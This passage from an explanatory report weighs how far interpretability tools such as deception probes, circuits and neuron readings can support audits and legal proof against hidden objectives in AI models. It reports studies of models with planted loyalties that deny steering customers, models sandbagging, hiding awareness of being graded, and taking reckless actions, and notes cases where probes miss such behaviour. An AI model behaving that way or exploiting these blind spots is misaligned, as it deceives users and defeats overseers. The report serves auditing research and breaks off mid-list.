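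The eighth model had a hidden loyalty to a fictional company called Bird Labs. When customers on an enterprise plan asked about renting AI chips, it steered them towards Bird Labs and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of the false denials when the system prompt said the customer was on the enterprise plan, with a false-positive rate of 2%. When the prompt said the customer was on the free plan, the probe caught only 2% of them. An auditor using a free account would therefore have found nothing wrong, even with full access to the activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when dealing with free users.

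### What Anthropic has found in its own models

Anthropic has used these methods on models whose internals most outsiders can't inspect. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the company described trying to suppress activations that represented awareness of being tested. In some conditions the model then misbehaved more often. This suggests that some of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test, although suppressing activations can also disturb a model in other ways. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) describes a similar 2026 test of Mythos Preview that looked for awareness the model hadn't put into words.

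Anthropic also searched Mythos Preview for warning signs. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, lists features with names such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". According to *Section 4b*, another summary of the same system card, an automated system regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and used such features to look for cheating, deception and distress. People couldn't read that many transcripts, so a tool that picks out suspicious ones is useful even if many turn out to be harmless.

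Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, which was out by early June 2026, says that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability suggested it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. The UK AI Security Institute's replay of the July attack suggested the same thing without using interpretability. The June warning was correct, but it did not indicate how serious the next case would be.

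Some of Mythos 5's awareness of being graded was visible only in its internals. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, summarises Anthropic's findings from coding tasks where the automatic grader was easy to cheat. In about 24% of training episodes, the model's internals showed signs that it knew it was being graded, but it almost never wrote this down. This mainly affected how it presented its work, for example with more hedging, and not the code itself.

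By November, Anthropic was running such checks on whole sets of audit transcripts. According to cheema, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each Mythos 5.2 transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. The 43% figure is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, so it depends on the investigator's interpretation and the judge's scoring as well as on the model.

### What outside assessors have published

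Outside assessors have mostly published findings about what closed models do. The Transluce study of user identities and the UK AI Security Institute's replay relied on the models' outputs and visible reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic says the results agreed with its own assessment of how far the model could speed up AI research. METR's report on Mythos 5.2 is also about capabilities (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

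These organisations have done more with internals on open models, often by supplying tools. Apollo Research developed the deception probe, and the interpretability company Goodfire made the sparse autoencoders used in AuditBench. Transluce shared activation oracles with Hollinsworth and colleagues, who used them to investigate the model on which their probe had failed. That model was supposed to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The oracles' outputs supported the idea that it didn't always "believe" it had this goal. When the researchers gave the model an example of the behaviour, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

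Most published evidence from the internals of closed frontier models comes from the developers whose claims an auditor would want to check. A rival who doubts what Anthropic says about a model has little more reason to believe what Anthropic says about the model's activations. Embedded evaluators could change this if they ran the methods themselves and could publish their findings.

### Good leads, weak verdicts

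The trials with known answers used planted properties, which may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones. Nobody has a confirmed example of a highly capable model with a secret objective of its own, so it is still unknown whether auditors can use internals to distinguish such a model from an aligned one.

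The auditors' hosts also cooperated, and nobody gave the auditors a different model from the one in use. The red team in the sandbagging game planted habits to confuse the probes, but nobody optimised a model directly against the auditors' internal tools. These trials can show that a method works when the developer isn't doing everything it can to defeat it. That is enough for a company checking its own model, but not for a rival checking that company.

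Even so, internal tools are already useful to an auditor who treats their results as leads. Probes take little compute to run on every response, so an auditor can use them to find the few that deserve a closer look. In the sandbagging game, the blue team would have done better if it had given more weight to its probes on Cedar. Even a lead from an unreliable method can be useful, because the auditor can check it another way. When the sparse autoencoder results pointed to AI regulation, the agent questioned the model about policy until the model's answers showed its bias.

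When parties don't trust each other, it helps to turn a lead from the model's internals into a prompt that makes the model misbehave. Anyone who can query the model can then try the prompt, even without expertise in interpretability. But if an auditor examines the internals and finds nothing, the other side can't reproduce that result without the same access.

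## How reliable are the methods, and how would anyone measure that?

A police breathalyser is a good example of a validated measure. It measures a defined quantity, the concentration of alcohol in the breath. Technicians can find its error rate by testing it on gas with a known amount of alcohol, and two officers with two devices should get nearly the same reading. Researchers have also compared breath readings with blood samples, so a court has reason to believe the reading reflects how much a driver has drunk.

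Interpretability methods meet none of these four requirements well enough to settle a dispute between an inspector and a developer. Researchers have made the most progress in defining what they measure, especially for circuits, the sets of components that produce a particular behaviour.

### Scoring an explanation of a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary". The paper traced the behaviour to a circuit of attention heads, components that carry information from one place in the text to another. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others steer attention away from "John", and a group called name mover heads copies the remaining name into the answer.

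A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, then converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". The average difference in the full model was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". They then replaced the activations outside the circuit with averages that carried no information about which name was right. The circuit alone scored 3.10, so its faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance it reproduces, was 3.10/3.56, or 87%. The gap is larger in relative probabilities, because a difference of 3.10 makes "Mary" only about 22 times as likely as "John".

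A faithful circuit can still be a poor account of the model. When the researchers removed all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began to perform the same function. They therefore added two more criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Test | Result for this circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the circuit alone do the task about as well as the full model? | Remove everything outside the circuit | 87% |
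| Completeness | Does the circuit include everything the model uses for the task? | Remove the same parts from the circuit and the full model, then compare their scores | Small gaps for random removals, but gaps of up to 3.09 for the worst ones found |
| Minimality | Does every part of the circuit contribute? | For each part, look for a situation in which removing it matters | Every part changed the score by at least 1% |

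If removing components breaks the circuit but not the full model, the model has another route that is missing from the explanation. The largest gap Wang and colleagues found between the two scores after a removal was nearly as big as the full model's original score. They also built a cruder circuit without the backup heads. It scored within 0.1 of the full model, so measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed the missing parts.

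Completeness matters most for an audit. Suppose an auditor finds a circuit through which Acme's name influences a model's purchasing recommendation, and the developer removes it. If the model has a backup route, it will still favour Acme. An auditor who tries only a few random removals could easily miss that route.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable kinds of ablation. They varied whether they removed whole components or only the connections between them, whether they did so throughout the text or only at certain words, and what they put in place of the removed activations. The 87% score rose above 100% under some choices and fell below zero under others. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours "Mary" over "John" more strongly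 than the full model does, and a negative score means that it favours "John".

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether the researcher averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit is 100% faithful. But if the researcher first calculates a percentage for each sentence, the results are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the real circuit, too, averaging the percentages gave a substantially higher score. A few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can look good even when the circuit scores far too high on some sentences and far too low on others.

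Some of the disagreement arises because different ablations measure different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny model built to report what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only one useful piece of information, the position of each character. Replacing the connection's activations with zeros destroys that information and breaks the model, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. Replacing them with activations from another text does no harm, because the positions are the same in every text, so the connection seems irrelevant. An earlier study had scored three automatic circuit-finding methods against the circuit identified using zeros and found them imperfect, but all three were perfect when scored against the circuit identified using activations from another text.

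A standard would have to specify the type of ablation as well as the pass mark. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same method.

### What the benchmarks have found

A benchmark fixes these choices so that researchers can compare methods fairly. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) does this for four tasks and five models. It tests each method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them, and scores it by how far the circuits' faithfulness is from 1, so the best possible score is 0. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, random circuits scored about 0.7 and the best methods 0.03 or less, but on hard school science questions the best score was 0.18.

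The researchers also used a model trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check each method's output against the right answer. The best method distinguished the circuit's connections from the rest with an AUROC of 0.81. Exact activation patching, the best method on GPT-2, scored 0.28, worse than guessing. This may be because it is slow and the researchers ran it on fewer examples. Even so, good results on a widely studied model like GPT-2 may not carry over to other models.

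*MIB* also tests whether a method can find where a model stores a concept. People adding 17 and 25 carry a one, because 7 + 5 is 12, but they carry nothing when adding 30 and 47. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain activations hold the carried one. The researcher runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces those activations with the ones from 30 + 47. If the guess is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. With the best method and the best layer, Llama 3.1 8B gave the predicted answer 65% of the time and Gemma 2 2B gave it 44% of the time. It is unclear from these scores whether the method is poor or the guess about how the model adds is wrong.

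Sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's raw activations in this part of the benchmark. In one test, the concept to find was the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice list. The best scores for sparse autoencoders were 70% in Gemma and 67% in Llama, compared with 80% and 82% for raw activations. A method that Mueller and colleagues trained to find that concept scored 88% and 84%.

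Two other benchmarks from early 2025 also produced discouraging results. In AxBench, Wu, Arora and colleagues compared methods for detecting a concept in a model and for steering the model towards it. Prompting worked best for steering, and simple averages of labelled activations worked best for detection. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either. In SAEBench, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders with better scores on the usual technical measures weren't reliably more useful in practice.

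Researchers have since improved on *MIB*'s first results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several circuit-finding methods helped, as did discarding components whose importance was unstable. More flexible, non-linear methods located concepts substantially better. However, a method can be so flexible that it finds a good fit for almost any explanation.

Sengupta and colleagues want certifiers and insurers to use benchmarks like *MIB*. Its tasks involve names, sums and multiple-choice questions, so a high score is weak evidence that a method would find a secret loyalty in a model.

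### Testing a method on a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity in the fish that seemed to reflect the people's emotions. The researchers had deliberately tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false positives.

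*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment with BERT, an older language model. The researchers gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing. An uncorrected analysis of 300 sentences from film reviews still found correlations between some of its activations and whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted whether the review was positive better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations. Probe results can be harder to deal with, because a random network preserves some information about the words in its input.

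Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights and still found features that look meaningful. An auditor who presents a list of sensibly named features therefore hasn't shown that the model learned any of them.

Running the same analysis on a copy of the model with random weights is an easy precaution. If a probe finds a concept with 75% accuracy in the real model and 70% in the random copy, training accounts for only 5 percentage points. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests comparisons with copies in which only one part is random, and with versions saved partway through training.

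Inspectors need to know how often a method would lead them to accuse an honest developer. Tests on random copies of a model can't measure this, because they only show whether the method finds structure where there is none. Measuring it requires working models that are known to be honest. The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game had only three such models, and the blue team wrongly suspected all of them in the first phase.

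### Would a second auditor get the same answer?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how stable circuits are in GPT-2 small and two versions of a small Llama model. They searched for the circuit again in each of 100 new samples from the same data. They also reworded prompts and changed settings, such as how to average the results. Small changes often produced very different circuits.

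The researchers measured agreement by counting the connections that two circuits share and dividing by the number that appear in either. If two auditors each list 100 connections and 50 are on both lists, the result is 50/150, or 0.33. Part of the disagreement comes from the model itself. Even when the researchers calculated a connection's effect exactly, it varied a lot from one sentence to the next. Faster, approximate methods added more noise.

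Auditors who use sparse autoencoders may start from different lists of features. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same model and data, but from different random starting points, learned different features. In one large autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared across starting points.

Some disagreements would remain even with more data. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check a complete list of candidate explanations. One network learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways, such as by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking for each of the two acceptable combinations. The researchers tried just two candidate algorithms, and both matched the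 network's internal computation perfectly. They also found many different circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error.

If a regulator asks why a model did something, two experts could give conflicting answers that both pass the usual tests. This matters less if the regulator only wants a prediction. If both explanations imply that the model will recommend Acme whenever it can, a customer can act on that without knowing which is right. But explanations that agree on the test data may disagree elsewhere. To support a claim that a model lacks some property, an auditor would have to rule out the property under every explanation that fits, including those nobody has thought of.

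Peer review doesn't reliably catch contradictions between studies. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared because their methods differed.

### Whether a reading tracks the property

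A probe's error rate applies only to cases like the ones researchers measured it on. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe, for instance, caught nearly all of one model's false denials to enterprise customers but almost none of those to free users. An inspector who reported only one of these results could mislead a regulator about the model, even though the report was true.

Sparse autoencoder features can fail less visibly. Lan and colleagues list absorption as one problem, in which a feature seems to represent a concept but doesn't activate for some examples of it because another feature activates instead. For instance, a feature labeled "recommending a business partner" might stay inactive when the model recommends Acme, because a separate Acme feature covers that case. An inspector watching only the first feature would miss the recommendation. Lan and colleagues recommend checking how many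 known examples of a concept a feature detects.

Auditors can also remove the information that a probe reads and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If a probe for lying is tested this way and the model keeps lying, the probe may have detected something that merely accompanies lying, or the model may have a backup mechanism, as GPT-2 did for predicting names. A change in behaviour is therefore more informative than no change, which makes it harder to prove that a model is safe.

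### Are individual neurons readable after all?

Much of this work assumes that researchers must untangle a model's activations before they can read them. In autumn 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic challenged that assumption by returning to neurons, the individual units in a part of each layer called the MLP. Many researchers had given up on reading single neurons because they seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

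Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that about 7% more have two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it studied, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and thinks that many apparently unrelated jobs grew out of one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

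Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on researchers' judgement about how weak an activation to include and what to regard as one job. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to sea voyages in general.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether short descriptions of neurons predict what the neurons do. Using only a description, an AI model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate a neuron. But the test compared activating passages with random text, which are fairly easy to tell apart. If a neuron's description is "Colorado", the test doesn't show whether the neuron also responds to Utah. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and had an AI model imitate its strong activations from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The researchers accept that some neurons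 have several unrelated functions.

They also set the weakest 92% of activations to zero in the part of the model they studied, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. That suggests an auditor could ignore most neurons at any given moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a follow-up on 23 open models, allowed the same rise in loss and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token, and the largest about 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons is readable, an auditor would need automated help to read that many.

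In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

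Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, covers practical uses. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested appear to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

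Researchers have not settled on neurons as the basic unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) reports that groups of neurons work better than sparse autoencoder features for steering. For AlexNet, an older image model, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* favours broad patterns across many neurons over single neurons.

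An audit standard written in 2024 might well have told auditors to search sparse autoencoder features, and it would already need revising. Neurons are part of the model, so two auditors would at least examine the same ones. But a standard would last longer if it left open which unit to examine and specified the required performance instead: which claim a tool can check, on what kinds of model, and with what rates of misses and false alarms.

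### Attempts to write standards

Lan and colleagues say that interpretability has no widely accepted and consistently enforced way of auditing its own experiments. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms of published work, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. Their first examples are basic practices, such as testing a method on random baselines, reporting the cases where it fails, and following up a probe with an intervention. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on.

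Lan and colleagues based their system partly on a biology standard that lists the minimum information researchers must report about certain gene experiments. A similar list would be useful in interpretability, since readers can't interpret a faithfulness score without knowing the type of ablation. But Lan and colleagues warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they don't want anyone to trust their system until it has been tested in practice.

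Official bodies have mostly dealt with explanation in general terms. In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI. One is that an explanation should correctly reflect how a system reached its output, but NIST set no required level of accuracy. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification from 2025, describes approaches to explainability for different audiences. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the EU AI Office oversaw, doesn't specify what evaluators should measure in a model's activations.

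None of these documents sets an error rate for tools that read the internals of a general-purpose model. A standards body could measure one by running auditing games on its own collection of altered and unaltered models. These models would serve the same purpose as the breathalyser technician's gas. *MIB* already keeps part of its test data private so that researchers can't tune their methods to it, and the standards body could do the same with whole models. It would have to keep adding new ones, because a developer with something to hide would try to learn which kinds of model the tools had missed.

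## What standard of proof would a regulator, court or treaty partner need?

A regulator needs much weaker evidence to question a developer than a government needs to accuse another state of breaking a treaty. A positive result from an accurate detector of hidden objectives could justify an inquiry or a delayed release, but on its own it would rarely justify a fine or an accusation.

In each of these decisions, the decision-maker can err by acting against an honest developer, which causes a loss *F*, or by leaving a dishonest one alone, which causes a loss *M*. If *p* is the probability that the model has a hidden objective, acting is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). The losses below are invented, and only their ratio matters.

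| Decision | Cost of acting against an honest party (*F*) | Cost of not acting against a dishonest one (*M*) | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Delay a release | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Fine a company | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Accuse a state | 95 | 5 | 95% |

A mistaken inquiry mostly wastes staff time, so a small suspicion is enough to open one. Holding back from a fine does less harm than it may seem, because the regulator can still delay the release and keep investigating. A false accusation could end a treaty that was working.

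### Why half of the alarms could be false

Suppose a regulator audits 10,000 models, and 100 of them (1%) have a hidden objective. The detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the honest models, rates close to those Apollo Research's deception probe achieved on single responses. The regulator gets 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about 49% of alarms are correct. Of the 9,806 models that pass, five have a hidden objective, or about 0.05%.

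With the invented costs above, an alarm would justify an inquiry and a delay but not a fine. The result also depends heavily on how common hidden objectives are.

| Share of audited models with a hidden objective | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance that a model that passes has a hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 49% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 91% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 99% | 5% |

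Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, but a regulator rarely starts with a model picked at random. If a whistleblower has already reported that the developer planted a loyalty in the model, the regulator might reasonably set the starting probability at 10% or 50%, which would make the same alarm strong evidence. Running the same probe again would add much less, because whatever might have caused a false alarm the first time would probably cause another.

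### When the error rates don't carry over

All of these figures assume that the detector's error rate on the audited model will be the same as in the experiments, but recent results give little reason to expect that.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of Gemini models working as agents. The researchers replayed the records through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probes to its activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With its threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification, but with the threshold set to flag 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

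Suppose a detector for whole models caught 18.9% of those with hidden objectives and falsely flagged 1% of those without. If 1% of models had a hidden objective, an alarm would be right about 16% of the time instead of 49%. A pass would lower the probability of a hidden objective only from 1% to about 0.8%, so it would give almost no reassurance.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the kind of deception. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes had a perfect AUROC on the kind of data they were trained on, but the best scored only 0.722 on two new datasets combined. Most did very well on the new dataset that resembled their training data, where the answers were identical and the instructions determined whether they were deceptive. On the other, where the deception was in the answer, the best score was 0.706. Apollo's probe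 had scored 0.964 on that dataset using a larger model, so model size may explain part of the difference.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception probes also flag some honest responses. They found much more potential for improvement in matching probes to particular kinds of deception than in using a single probe for every kind, and they advise organisations to decide which threat concerns them and choose a probe for it. A regulator who did this would know more about what an alarm meant, but a pass would be evidence about only that kind of deception.

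A regulator also has to judge a whole model, not single responses. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of an honest model's responses, an audit of 1,000 responses will produce about ten false flags. The regulator would need a rule for how many flags are too many, and that rule would have its own error rate.

### A probe result in an American court

American federal courts treat whether a jury may hear an expert's evidence as a separate question from who wins. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever calls an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case.

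In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors that a judge can consider when assessing a scientific method, none of them decisive. Suppose a government expert wants to testify that a probe detected a model lying when it denied favouring Acme.

| *Daubert* factor | How a deception probe does |
|---|---|
| Can people test the method, and have they? | Yes, on models that researchers prompted or trained to lie |
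| Has it gone through peer review and publication? | Partly; much of the work is recent |
| What is its known or potential error rate? | Known for some datasets, but not for the model in the case |
| Do standards control how people use it? | No accepted standard for the training data or the threshold |
| Do experts in the field generally accept it? | As a research tool, but not as proof that a model lied |

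A judge might let an expert testify that a model's activations resembled those of models that were lying, but exclude the conclusion that this model lied. Rule 702's last requirement, that the expert reliably apply the method to the facts of the case, would probably be the hardest to meet.

State courts can be stricter. California's courts usually require that experts generally accept a new scientific technique before a jury hears evidence based on it. This rule could keep out evidence from a probe if the attorney general sought a penalty under SB 53.

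Even if the judge admits the evidence, the government must still prove its claim, which in most civil cases means showing that it is more likely true than not. An alarm that is right 49% of the time falls just short of that standard on its own, but it could help the government win if there were also messages from staff or a prompt that reliably brings out the favouritism.

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

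Some interpretability tools, such as activation oracles, are AI models. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks American rules are mostly adequate for such evidence, because experts must show that the AI tools they rely on are reliable. The gap is that a non-expert witness might simply repeat an AI system's conclusion.

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, according to the law firm Proskauer. A year later, the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it, and said the new version would need another round of public comment (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

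Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls—But Is That Such a Bad Thing?* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needed the rule at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by November, officials were slowly moving toward shelving the AI rules project.

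The revised draft has no legal force, but its explanatory note is a useful guide to what a sceptical judge might ask about an activation oracle:

- Has anyone validated the tool in circumstances similar enough to this case?
- Can others reproduce or audit its output?
- Have people independent of its developer evaluated it?
- Does the other side know enough about how it works to challenge it?

Under the note, a court should usually reject an AI process that nobody can explain. The party offering it could still succeed if an expert described how the system was trained and the party showed a low error rate, for example through validation studies. An inspector could therefore use an oracle without fully understanding it, but would need error rates that researchers don't yet have.

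If inspectors reveal how a probe works, a developer can train its next model to defeat it, but if they keep the probe secret, the developer can fairly object that it cannot challenge the result. A court could let the developer's experts examine the probe under a confidentiality order, though inspectors might then have to replace it before the next audit.

### What the European Commission would have to prove

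The EU AI Act has different thresholds for different steps. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. If the Commission does its own evaluation and has a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can ask the developer to reduce that risk. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

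A probe result might well be enough for an alert, and it could contribute to a serious concern. A fine would be harder to justify. The Act doesn't say how certain the Commission must be, but in competition cases EU courts require it to prove an infringement with precise and consistent evidence, and they give the company the benefit of the doubt. Courts would probably expect something similar under the Act. They also look at the evidence as a whole, so the probe result wouldn't have to prove the case alone.

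The Commission may seldom need to prove that a model has a hidden objective, because it can also fine a developer for giving false information or refusing access to a model, and documents can prove either. A regulator with immature tools may find a clear duty to cooperate more useful than a duty to build a model without hidden objectives.

### Accusing a state

The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity against a state. Most disputes over an AI treaty would never reach a court, but a government alleging a breach would still have to convince its own officials and its allies. Current probes are far from good enough to do that. The accused state could say that the inspectors had tuned the tool to find a breach, and few other governments could check whether that was true.

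In the earlier game between two developers, a party that detects a breach starts racing. If it did so after every alarm and 1% of its partners were cheating, the error rates above imply that about half of its retaliation would be against honest partners. It would do better to respond to an alarm by asking questions or requesting another inspection, as arms-control treaties often allow.

### How bank supervisors judge models

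Banks have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. Their American supervisors issued guidance on the risks of these models in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, banks should check a model more rigorously when more depends on it. The people who check it need expertise, independence and enough influence to get it changed, a combination the guidance calls "effective challenge".

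One part of the check assesses a model's "conceptual soundness", meaning whether its design and assumptions make sense. For some models, the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be more practical than studying the underlying theory. Another part of the check compares the model's outputs with later outcomes.

A deception probe is also a statistical model, so a regulator could check it in the same way, except that its results are hard to compare with later events. A bank that predicts which borrowers will default can see a few years later who did. But a regulator who clears an AI model may never find out whether it had a hidden objective, so the most important errors would go unrecorded. Auditing games can fill part of this gap.

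The new guidance doesn't apply to generative AI or AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, describes these models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and says the supervisors plan to ask for information about how banks use them. The guidance isn't enforceable, so a bank that ignores it won't face criticism for that alone. The guidance shows that supervisors can accept interpretability as one kind of evidence, but it doesn't set a required level of accuracy.

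### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that people can use a system safely for a particular purpose. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, whereas in court the accuser usually has to prove the case. Companies already write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil rigs.

Reversing the burden of proof changes who is disadvantaged by weak interpretability methods. They protect the developer if a regulator has to prove that a model has a hidden objective, but they could stop the release if the developer has to show that the model has none.

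Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts. For the claim that a model doesn't secretly favour Acme, they might look like this:

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What "safe enough" means | Acme's name changes fewer than 1 in 1,000 purchasing recommendations |
| Argument | Why the evidence shows that the developer has met the objective | Nobody trained the model to favour Acme, and tests would have revealed a bias that arose by accident |
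| Evidence | Facts that support the argument | Matched prompts, a search of the training data, patching experiments |
| Scope | The conditions under which the case holds | This version of the weights, with this system prompt, for all customer plans |

Most early safety cases argue that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and behavioural tests can support that argument. Buhl and colleagues expect it to stop working as models improve. Developers will then have to argue that safeguards would contain the model or that it wouldn't use its dangerous abilities. Because a model may change its behaviour to pass a test, Buhl and colleagues think safety cases may increasingly need evidence from model internals, but they describe the methods for obtaining it as too new to rely on.

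They also give a sample objective of less than a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No interpretability method can support a number like that today. A developer could set an easier objective, such as staying below certain capability thresholds, but would then have to explain why that keeps the risk low enough.

Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own objectives, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing that argument (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). They asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. By the same comparison, an alarm from the detector is informative because it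 is 95 times as likely for a model with a hidden objective as for an honest one.

The reviewers judged that the tests gave "moderate confirmation" that the model lacked the abilities those tasks measured, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked them in real use. They gave no numerical estimates because these would have been too subjective. Google DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires much stealth, citing the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. Better evidence from model internals might have helped determine whether the model was sandbagging, but it couldn't have shown that severe harm requires much stealth.

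Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance and that there is little empirical evidence that they work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that safety cases for AI alignment differ significantly from established safety-case practice in other industries. An interpretability result could add to the false assurance if reviewers find it impressive but can't judge it.

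### A proposed protocol, step by step

Seth and Sankarapu have the most concrete proposal for turning interpretability results into evidence that outsiders can check. Their voluntary pilot has six elements:

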